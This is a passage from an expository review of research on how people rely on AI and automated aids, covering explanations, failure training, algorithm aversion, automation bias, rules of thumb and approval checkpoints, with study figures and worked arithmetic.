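This is only weak evidence that knowing about the system did harm. The difference between 22.6% and 14.6% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.084). The difference per word was significant, but Rismani and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and the result fell just short of significance once they adjusted for whether participants were native English speakers. In their eight-person pilot, the difference went the other way (11% against 22%). Still, there is no sign that the longer video helped people catch mistakes, and little reason why it should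 have, since it covered how the assistant produced suggestions but not where to expect errors.

### Explanations of single answers

Most users see reasons for a particular answer, never a formula or a technical video. Many studies had found that people make better decisions with such explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their score, even if their judgement had not improved. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

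They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

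On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the answer gave 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on it less.

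Explanations can also teach people about the task. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons pilates suits her. A *contrastive* explanation starts with resistance training, which many people would choose, and points out that it may build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility.

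After 14 such choices, everyone answered five more questions without AI. With adjustment for their scores beforehand, the results were:

| Help during the 14 choices | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI with ordinary explanations | 39% |
| AI with contrastive explanations | 47% |

Contrastive explanations were better than ordinary ones by a statistically significant margin. Ordinary explanations were not significantly better than no help. People's sense of their competence did not correlate with how much they had learned.

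However, contrastive explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Across all the groups with AI, people answered only 14% of these questions correctly, compared with 29% for people without AI. This may be partly because Buçinca and colleagues had the AI recommend a popular wrong answer, which the contrastive explanation compared with another wrong answer.

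The participants had learned about exercise but not about where this AI fails. They had improved the kind of skill that the doctor in the opening section gets from medical knowledge. This might help them recognize more errors later, but the experiment took place in one session and did not test this.

### Why operators of machines benefit more

Research on automation is much more favourable to transparency than the experiments on explanations are. Of 15 studies that Wickens and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that transparency made automation failures less harmful, and none found that it made them more harmful. The count doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

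Part of the difference is in what people see. For Wickens, transparency includes displays of what the automation is doing, the raw data it uses, its stated reliability, its reasons for a decision, and training on how it works and when it could fail. One cockpit display in the talk shows two altitude targets, a restriction to 3,500 feet at a point on the route and a cleared altitude of 25,000 feet. It highlights the target the autopilot is following. A pilot who expected the plane to keep climbing past 3,500 feet can see immediately that it won't.

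This display would look different if the autopilot were following the wrong target. In the experiments, however, people often saw a sensible-sounding explanation whether or not the answer was correct. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer option, right or wrong. In the exercise study, a language model received the recommendation and wrote reasons for it.

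Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that an explanation looks convincing with probability *c* when the AI is right and *w* when it is wrong. After seeing a convincing explanation, a person should multiply the odds that the AI is right by *c*/*w*. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the explanation is almost no evidence. The table starts from an AI that is right 84% of the time, with invented figures for *c* and *w*:

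| What the user sees | Looks fine when AI is right (*c*) | Looks fine when AI is wrong (*w*) | Chance AI is right if it looks fine | Chance AI is right if it looks bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent justification | 95% | 90% | 85% | 72% |
| Data that can expose the error | 95% | 20% | 96% | 25% |

People often become more confident after reading a fluent justification, when their confidence should stay about the same. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva calls this effect "an illusion of understanding" and says that users tend to process explanations quickly and intuitively instead of thinking them through.

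The two bodies of research also conflict less than they seem to, because they define transparency differently. Wickens counts a system as transparent if it reports its confidence, such as 70%. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to everyone who worked with it and measured only what explanations added. Their result therefore isn't evidence against showing confidence, nor is it direct evidence for it, since nobody saw the AI's answer without its confidence.

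Machines such as autopilots also have a limited number of states, and their operators usually know what the machine should be doing. A cover letter can fail in many more ways, and people may disagree about whether it has failed. Pilots train for years, while most participants in the explanation experiments were online workers new to the task. None of these experiments gave the same people both a state display and a persuasive explanation for the same task, so it is hard to tell how much each difference matters.

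The message about the unusual apartment was closer to a cockpit display than to an explanation, because it directed people's attention to the case in front of them. The people estimating prices did not have to see inside the model, but someone had to read its formula first to know which apartments would cause trouble. Nobody can read a large language model's billions of numbers this way, so anyone who wants to warn its users has to find most of its failures by testing it.

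## Does showing people a system's failures make them better judges of it?

One use for failures found in testing is to show people some of them before they start work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this with 24 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's life support system in a simulation. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the cause and listed the repair steps. The students had learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session, and they could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading took a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, so checking took some effort.

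### Meeting a failure and hearing of one

The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. Half of them then trained with an aid that made no mistakes. For the other half, the aid did not report two of the ten training faults, and the experimenters made sure the students found out. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. This fault was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only been warned, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training.

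Students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen, though. Those who had seen the alarm fail to sound took more readings while everything seemed fine (19 a minute, compared with 14 for the other students). But when the aid named a cause, both groups looked up only about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm it. At the end of the test the aid named a wrong cause, and 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but took no more readings than other students while the aid was silent.

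The students distrusted only the function that had failed, which Lee and See call specificity. Training therefore has to include a failure of every function that matters. This is feasible for an aid with an alarm and a diagnosis, but much harder for a language model that people use to draft, summarise, calculate and search.

The students who had received only a warning caught up quickly. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of them overlooked it, about as few as in the other group. They had learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others learned in training. These percentages come from only about ten people per group.

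A larger experiment had a similar result. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, told 88 students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, while the extra checking lasted to the end. But the longest sessions took about two hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the effect would last through months of good results.

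Checking more did not always help. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the numbers without properly taking them in. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results fit this claim if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students in every trained group still missed a failure or followed wrong advice. They do not support the stronger claim that training has no effect.

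The students mostly gained a habit of checking. They already knew how to diagnose a fault by hand, and seeing the aid fail made them do so more often. It did not teach them which diagnoses the aid tended to get wrong. Someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar subject may have no readings to look up and may not know how to work out the answer themselves, so a reminder to check would help them less.

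### Telling people about limitations

A warning is much easier to provide than a training session, and the Berlin students may have ignored theirs because it was so general. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested more specific warnings. They asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI system that estimates from a picture whether a skin lesion is melanoma. Participants saw one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three showed predictions made with high confidence, low confidence, or one of each. The last added that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot.

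Everyone then rated how much they trusted the AI's prediction in each of 15 cases and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with several measures of the AI's actual performance. Only the version that disclosed the weakness made a reliable difference to calibration, and only in ratings of individual cases. Even in those ratings, it differed from the version without examples in just three of six analyses for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. It made no difference whether the examples showed the AI at its best or its worst. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases.

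The study's design gave participants little to learn from. They saw the AI's predictions without ever finding out which were right. The disclosure
 described the AI as fragile but didn't identify which lesions it tended to get wrong.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they read beforehand. About 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust ratings were came from which set of 15 cases they were given, and about another 3% came from the introduction. Some of that 31% may reflect the AI being right more often in some sets than in others. A person who rated every prediction at 70% would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another, even if they noticed no difference between the AI's predictions. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed much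 less than the 31% figure implies.

### From single failures to patterns

A person who is supposed to know when to take over needs a description of the cases on which the system fails. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a method that produces such descriptions automatically and teaches them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, later broke it down into four stages:

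1. *Find the errors.* Researchers collect cases with known answers and record where the AI is right and wrong. Mozannar's team also recorded how people did alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer.
2. *Describe the patterns.* A program arranges the cases so that similar ones lie close together, and searches for clusters in which people rely on the AI when they should not, or ignore it when they should use it. A language model then describes each cluster in words.
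3. *Teach them.* The learner tries a case with the AI's answer in view and finds out whether each of them was right. Then the learner reads the description of the whole cluster, with advice on whether to use the AI there. Cases that the learner got wrong come round again.
4. *Test the users.* Researchers measure whether people who had the lessons do better than people who did not.

The second stage is hard because a description has to exclude cases as well as include them. One cluster contained pictures of empty highways at night. The language model's first description included the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of cars, since captions rarely describe what is absent. The program then searched for a picture outside the cluster that fitted the description well, and found a city street at night full of cars. It also searched for a picture inside the cluster that fitted badly.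 The language model used these counterexamples to revise its description until it specified an uncongested highway.

Not every pattern is worth a lesson. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to choose:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

Suppose that an AI system gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A pattern fits 60 of the answers, and half of those are wrong. Its coverage is 30/100, or 0.30, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1.0. The table compares it with two less useful patterns from the same 1,000 answers:

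| Pattern | Answers that fit | Wrong among them | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 5 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Worth teaching | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Very broad | 600 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The narrow pattern is reliable but covers very few of the errors. The broad one, which might be "problems with several steps", includes most of the errors, but people who avoided the AI on all those problems would also miss 520 right answers. Someone who learns the useful pattern and stops using the AI for those 60 cases still faces 70 wrong answers among the other 940, so the error rate on the answers they accept falls only from 10% to about 7.4%.

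Stringham and colleagues set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three, and suggest a lower threshold where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They then checked whether real systems have error patterns that meet it. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one needs, the language model GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, so there was something to teach people, but the patterns covered only 37.6% of its errors.

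### Do people make better decisions after the lessons?

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people had to say whether a blurred street picture contained a traffic light. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI 79%. People who had the AI's help but no lessons scored 77.2%, and those who had also taken the lessons scored 82.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Both of these groups had read a fact sheet that gave the AI's accuracy on several kinds of picture, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights, so the lessons seem to have helped more than the figures alone.

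It is less clear what the descriptions added. Another group practised, with feedback, on cases that a different program had selected, and never read the descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than people who had no lessons. But with about 50 people in each group, 80.4% is also too close to 82.6% to show that the descriptions made the difference.

The other task was a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5 as the assistant. Here the lessons did not help. People scored 74.4% with them and 75.0% without.

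A little arithmetic suggests one reason. Suppose that a pattern fits a share *q* of all cases, that the AI is right on a share *a* of those, and that a person working alone would be right on a share *h*. If the person learns the pattern perfectly and takes over every such case, overall accuracy rises by

*q*(*h* − *a*).

In the opening section's example, this is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6), or two percentage points. On the exam questions, people working alone were right only 52.8% of the time. If a pattern fits 6% of the questions and the AI gets half of those wrong, people could answer them all in the AI's place. But if they are no better on these questions than on the rest, that would raise overall accuracy by less than a fifth of a percentage point, even if they recognize every one.

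The descriptions may also have been poor. Stringham and colleagues tested how well several methods recovered known patterns, scoring each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method from the 2023 experiments never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions at about that level often left out something important. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, averaging up to 4.5.

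### Can people predict the failures?

Because accuracy can hide what people have learned, Stringham and colleagues measured more directly how well people judge the AI. They showed 20 participants 20 exam questions and asked whether they would use the AI for each one, would not, or were uncertain. The participants didn't have to answer the questions themselves. They then took lessons based on the 2023 descriptions and went through the same questions again.

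Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages measured in standard deviations) was 0.88, which is conventionally large. But the results varied a great deal by subject:

| Kind of question | Share judged correctly before | Share judged correctly after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
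| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fits none of the patterns | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The collapse on moral scenarios seems to have come from people applying a lesson too widely. No lesson mentioned moral scenarios, but people had learned that the AI did well on questions related to sociology, which moral questions can resemble. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. A failure pattern is only useful if people can tell which cases belong to it, and a vague description can leave them worse off than no description.

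There are several reasons to be careful with the overall gain. Participants saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group did so without lessons, so some of the improvement might have come from the second look. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried online workers but, even after rewriting the instructions, trusted only two of six to have understood the task.

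The marking is also a problem. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the patterns, and the right response to these was to recognise that no lesson applied. People could hardly have known that before the lessons, and they scored zero on these questions. Afterwards they scored 0.63, which would by itself raise the average score across all 20 questions by about 16 percentage points. The average gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for the rest. So much of the improvement, perhaps most of it, may reflect people learning when to answer "uncertain" rather than learning to predict where an AI system will fail.

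### How long a lesson lasts

The lessons were about GPT-3.5, which newer models had long surpassed by the time of the 2025 experiment. On the same 4,900 mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five error patterns worth teaching, while the later GPT-4o had one, which covered only 11.2% of its errors. A worker who had memorised all five patterns and then switched to GPT-4o would be wary of at least four kinds of problem that no longer warranted a lesson, and would have no rule for almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

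New lessons also take more work to write as systems improve. In the example above, 1,000 marked answers contained 30 errors of one kind. If a new version is wrong only 1% of the time, and the same pattern still covers 30% of its errors, someone has to mark 10,000 answers to find another 30. Updates can also add new errors, so people cannot simply keep using the old patterns in the meantime.

### When one error puts people off

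An outdated lesson leads people to reject answers that have become reliable. Seeing an error can do the same even when the system is better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this tendency and tested it in five studies with more than 2,300 people. In most of them, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. They then chose whether their own forecasts or those of a statistical model would decide their bonus. (In one study, the alternative was another person's forecasts.)

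Participants who had first watched the model make a series of forecasts and learned the true results were less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it forecast, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Of the people who had seen both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83% had seen the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

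The participants' loss of confidence was partly reasonable, because the experimenters had introduced the model as the sophisticated work of thoughtful analysts, and participants then saw it miss by about 23 percentile points on average. Their mistake was to judge the model more harshly than the human. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in every study that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

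The Berlin students had also lost trust after a failure, but they kept using the aid and checked it more. The forecasters couldn't do this because they had to choose one source for all the forecasts that counted. The difference matters because checking takes time, whereas taking over reduces accuracy whenever the AI would have been right. Having to use the AI for everything or not at all may therefore make aversion look worse than it would be at work. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people are willing to rely on a flawed algorithm when they can adjust it, even a little.

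*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis, found that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer humans.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar reaction to an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 people watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

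Bids fell by only six cents between the first group and the last. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents in the three groups, a fall of 20 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could, which might explain part of the difference. Everyone had seen at least one error, so the experiment could not show how people react to the first one.

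Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool failed on, so that some people saw it fail on the simplest ones and others on the most complex. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because a tool that fails where a person would succeed is harder to predict. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number of failures people saw affected their bids more clearly than the type of failure did.

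## What rules of thumb do people use when they cannot inspect the system?

Most people who use AI at work haven't been taught where it fails, and they rarely have time to check everything it produces. *Human vs Machine*, a post by the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes London social workers who take calls about children who may be at risk and have to process 10 to 15 cases a day. If a risk-scoring tool rates a child as low risk, a social worker can't investigate the tool before deciding what to do. She needs a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding quickly with little information, such as "follow the score unless something on the call worries me".

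People need rules like this even when nothing is hidden from them, because they share work with colleagues and instruments and cannot redo all of it themselves.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), gives a detailed example of shared work. A jet has to slow down to land, and its crew extend panels on the wings so that it can fly safely at lower speeds. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. On the MD-80, the airliner in the example, neither pilot has to memorise these speeds:

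1. A display shows the plane's weight.
2. One pilot finds the card for that weight in a booklet and puts it where both can see it.
3. That pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the other repeats them.
4. Both pilots slide small markers around the rims of their own airspeed dials to show the speeds.
5. As the needle approaches a marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other moves the lever.

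Hutchins, who observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit, argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. This is an example of *distributed cognition*, in which people, instruments and procedures share a mental task such as remembering or deciding.

Each pilot therefore has to rely on someone else's work. Close to the ground, the pilot flying may hear "five knots fast" and correct the speed without looking at the dial. Airline procedures specify some checks. Before landing, for example, both pilots compare their markers with the card and with each other's dials. Hutchins suggests that how many more checks they make may depend on how much time they have and whether things seem to be going well. So even here, the crew use a rule of thumb and look harder when something seems wrong.

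The rule works in a cockpit because the crew has many chances to notice a mistake. Each card has the weight printed on it and sits a few inches below the weight display, so a pilot who picked the wrong card can see the mismatch. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of Hutchins's work on ships, adds that members of a navigation team have often done each other's jobs and can see each other's work, so they can step in when someone makes a mistake.

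A person who works with a language model has never done the model's job and usually sees only its output. They have to judge from that output whether something is wrong, and many errors look correct.

### Biases or efficient rules?

In the 1970s, Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky showed that heuristics lead to predictable errors. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an instance. Nesta's post describes a hypothetical social worker called Molly who hears about shouting in a family's home. The tool rates the child as low risk, but Molly sends the case for a visit because a colleague had told her that morning about a child who died after similar reports.

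Helm, McCormick and Reyna quote Tversky and Kahneman's remark that people keep useful heuristics "even though they occasionally lead to errors in prediction or estimation".

Herbert Simon had earlier described heuristics as a sensible response to limited time and knowledge. People cannot compare every option, so they look for one that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, went further and argued that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated method if it fits its environment. In a study of 236 applicants to an airline, Gigerenzer and colleagues used a simple rule to predict which of two applicants would perform better. The rule was more accurate than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and used less than half of the available information.

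It may seem odd that ignoring information can help. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, who favour Gigerenzer's view, point to a standard result about prediction:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Someone who has noticed five of an AI system's failures may do better with a crude rule, such as "check any figure that comes from a table", than with an elaborate theory based on the same five cases. A complicated method can have low bias, which is the error that remains when a method is too simple to capture the real pattern. But it can also have high variance, which is the error that comes from fitting accidents in the particular examples it learned from, especially if it has few examples.

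The pilots Hutchins studied use a simple rule that fits its environment unusually well. On the final approach, one pilot has to announce when the speed is more than five knots off target. The base of the target marker happens to be about ten knots wide, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of the marker instead of subtracting one number from another. An engineer who wrote the specifications for another airliner's dial told Hutchins that they did not include this width. A redesign could therefore break the pilots' rule without the designers knowing it existed, much as an update to an AI system can break a rule its users have learned.

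The two views have much the same implication for AI. Whether a rule such as "accept the answer if it sounds confident" is good depends on whether confident answers are more often right in that line of work. But a person may not be able to tell a good rule from a bad one by how it feels. In another of Nesta's invented cases, Molly again overrides a low-risk score, this time because a mother sounds more unstable on the phone than almost any parent she has dealt with in 20 years. She feels alarmed in both cases, but her alarm draws on long experience only in this one.

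### Following the machine

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a heuristic in which people use an automated recommendation instead of looking for information and weighing it themselves. This leads to errors of *omission*, in which the person misses a problem that the automation also missed, and errors of *commission*, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation. The Berlin students in the spacecraft simulation made both kinds of error when they overlooked faults that the aid had not reported and followed its wrong diagnoses.

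People may not know that they use this rule. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only reduce its power to idle.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role. People monitor automation less well when they also have manual tasks to do, and simple practice doesn't solve the problem. If this is right, automation bias comes partly from having too much else to do, not only from mistaken views of the system.

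The review also found automation bias in teams, which matters because organisations often add a second reviewer as a safeguard. Suppose two people each catch 60% of an AI system's errors. If they work independently, only 16% of the errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. If both use the same rule, such as accepting anything that looks professional, they miss the same 40%, and the second review may make everyone more confident without catching any more errors.

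S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, uses the term *machine heuristic* for the belief that machines are more accurate and objective than people. Sundar's 2020 framework for human–AI interaction describes two routes by which AI affects its users. On the *cue route*, something on the screen, such as an "AI" label, triggers a rule of thumb before the person has used the system. On the *action route*, the person forms a view by using it.

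Whether the second route corrects the first depends on what people can learn from use. In three experiments with 2,691 participants, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026) studied whether people use AI efficiently on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. People expected AI to save 56 seconds a task on average. It saved about 8 seconds, a saving that was not statistically significant, and on the easier tasks it made them 10 seconds slower.

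In the third experiment, some people did two tasks with AI and others did them alone. Everyone could then choose whether to use AI on two more easy tasks. People who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were more likely to think it was faster. They had not done the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison to correct this belief. The experiment measured beliefs about speed rather than accuracy, but a user who never sees the right answer has the same problem when judging accuracy.

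### Fluent writing as a sign of accuracy

People tend to believe what is easy to take in. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read against the background. Colour has nothing to do with truth, but trusting a whole document because it was clear and well organised made more sense before language models. A clear, well-organised report with references usually took a lot of work then, and a person able to write one often knew the subject.

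Language models have weakened the connection between fluency and accuracy, because they can write fluently about things they get wrong. In Gigerenzer's terms, the environment has changed and the rule of trusting fluent answers fits it less well. Fluency is still some evidence of accuracy if a particular system writes less clearly when it is wrong, but a user can only find this out by checking both clear and confusing answers against the truth.

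### What experts have to go on

Experts can also compare an output with their experience of the work. Bremhorst, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics and Out-of-the-Loop Decision Making*, call a summary of this experience a *frame of reference* and argue that it supports heuristic decisions. This matters especially for people who are out of the loop. In a case study, Bremhorst and colleagues compared how experts interpreted information from a conventional decision support system and from a generative AI chatbot, and found that their framework fitted both.

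*How Information Systems can Support Heuristic Decision Making* (Bremhorst and Jordan, 2023), an earlier pilot, looked at consultants who use heuristics to assess how organisations arrange shift work and to recommend changes. Such experience could also help people judge AI output. A consultant might notice at once that a proposed rota gives someone an early shift straight after a night shift, whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote it. The frame of reference helps the consultant judge the rota without knowing much about the chatbot.

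A study of how experts interpret information does not establish how often they are right, and their rules of thumb can mislead them. In *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making*, Rosenbacke (2024) asked physicians to think aloud and examined 330 of their clinical decisions with AI. (XAI stands for explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output.) Some physicians who felt unsure of their diagnosis switched to a wrong one from the AI, commonly when it came with an explanation. Others stopped looking for further information after the AI confirmed their wrong diagnosis, an error Rosenbacke calls *false confirmation*.

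Taking agreement as a sign of accuracy is often sensible. In the opening section's example, the worker alone is right 80% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, if the worker and the AI make mistakes independently, an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time in routine cases and 86% in unusual ones.

But the same misleading symptom may fool both a doctor and an AI. Suppose in unusual cases the AI is wrong whenever the worker is, and in another fifth of these cases too. Its accuracy is still 60%, but an answer they agree on is now right only 75% of the time. Agreement should therefore make the worker *less* confident than before seeing the AI's answer. The worker cannot tell which situation applies without learning the correct answers.

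### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a task but keeps reasoning about the problem, as when using a calculator. They treat AI as a third system of thought alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation.

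They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

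People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half of the time.

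The 80% figure probably overstates how much people gave up their own judgement, because many would have reached the same wrong answers without the chatbot. Access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, including those on which people did not consult the chatbot. If the whole effect came from the 53% of puzzles on which they did, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations, which is still a large loss but much smaller than 80. Following an answer also does not show that a person stopped thinking, since some may have considered the puzzle and found the explanation convincing.

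Surrender can even be a good policy. If the chatbot is right on a share *p* of puzzles, and people consult and follow it as they did in this experiment, the percentage they solve is

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*).

This is higher than the 45.8% for people working alone whenever *p* is above about 36%. People with access therefore did better overall even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. With one that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69%. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system is statistically superior. But a person who surrenders provides little protection when the system is wrong.

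A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit made no reliable difference to how often people followed wrong answers. Those with the limit followed 72% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 75% for those without it.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They were probably checking the answers more carefully, which they could do because the puzzles were short enough to solve in their heads. Greater suspicion alone would not explain the difference, because they also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%). They could not have learned to recognise a pattern in its errors, because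 these were assigned at random.

Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Even with both, people followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. But each person saw only seven puzzles, and the chatbot was wrong on about three, so they had little chance to learn from its mistakes.

### Checks that take one click

One response to this problem is to require people to approve the AI's work. Islam, Sami and colleagues (*Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, 2026) built a system that helps researchers review the scientific literature. At its checkpoints, the researcher has to approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 people, mostly students and researchers, rated how much they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a five-point scale,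 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

These are self-reports after a short trial, and people might check more carefully if their own published work were at stake. People who expected the system to save them more time also tended to trust it more, although nobody had completed a full review with it. This suggests that some of them were expressing a general attitude to AI, which is consistent with the machine heuristic.

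Islam and colleagues point out that a user can in principle pass each of their checkpoints with a single confirmation. The cockpit check has a similar weakness if both pilots only say "set and cross-checked". Hutchins describes a more complete version in which the pilots read out the speeds. A pilot can still misread a speed, but has to look at the dial to read it out. The equivalent in a literature review might be to copy the sentence in the source that supports a claim.

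### A decision tree, and what it needs

A *fast-and-frugal tree* is a heuristic that asks a few questions in order and can stop after any of them. The following tree, for someone in an accounts office, is an illustration and has not been tested:

1. *Can the action be undone?* If so, accept the AI's output and correct it later if necessary. An invoice in the wrong category is easy to move.
2. *If not, can the result be checked cheaply?* If so, check it before acting. Comparing a payment with the invoice takes a minute.
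3. *If not, does the case match a known failure pattern?* If so, do the work without the AI. Otherwise, accept the output.

The tree takes seconds to use and directs most of the worker's effort to cases where an error would be hard to fix. How well it works depends on what the worker knows. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 outputs. It is wrong on half of the 40 cases that belong to a failure pattern and on 5% of the other 960. The worker alone is right on 80% of the 40 failure-pattern cases.

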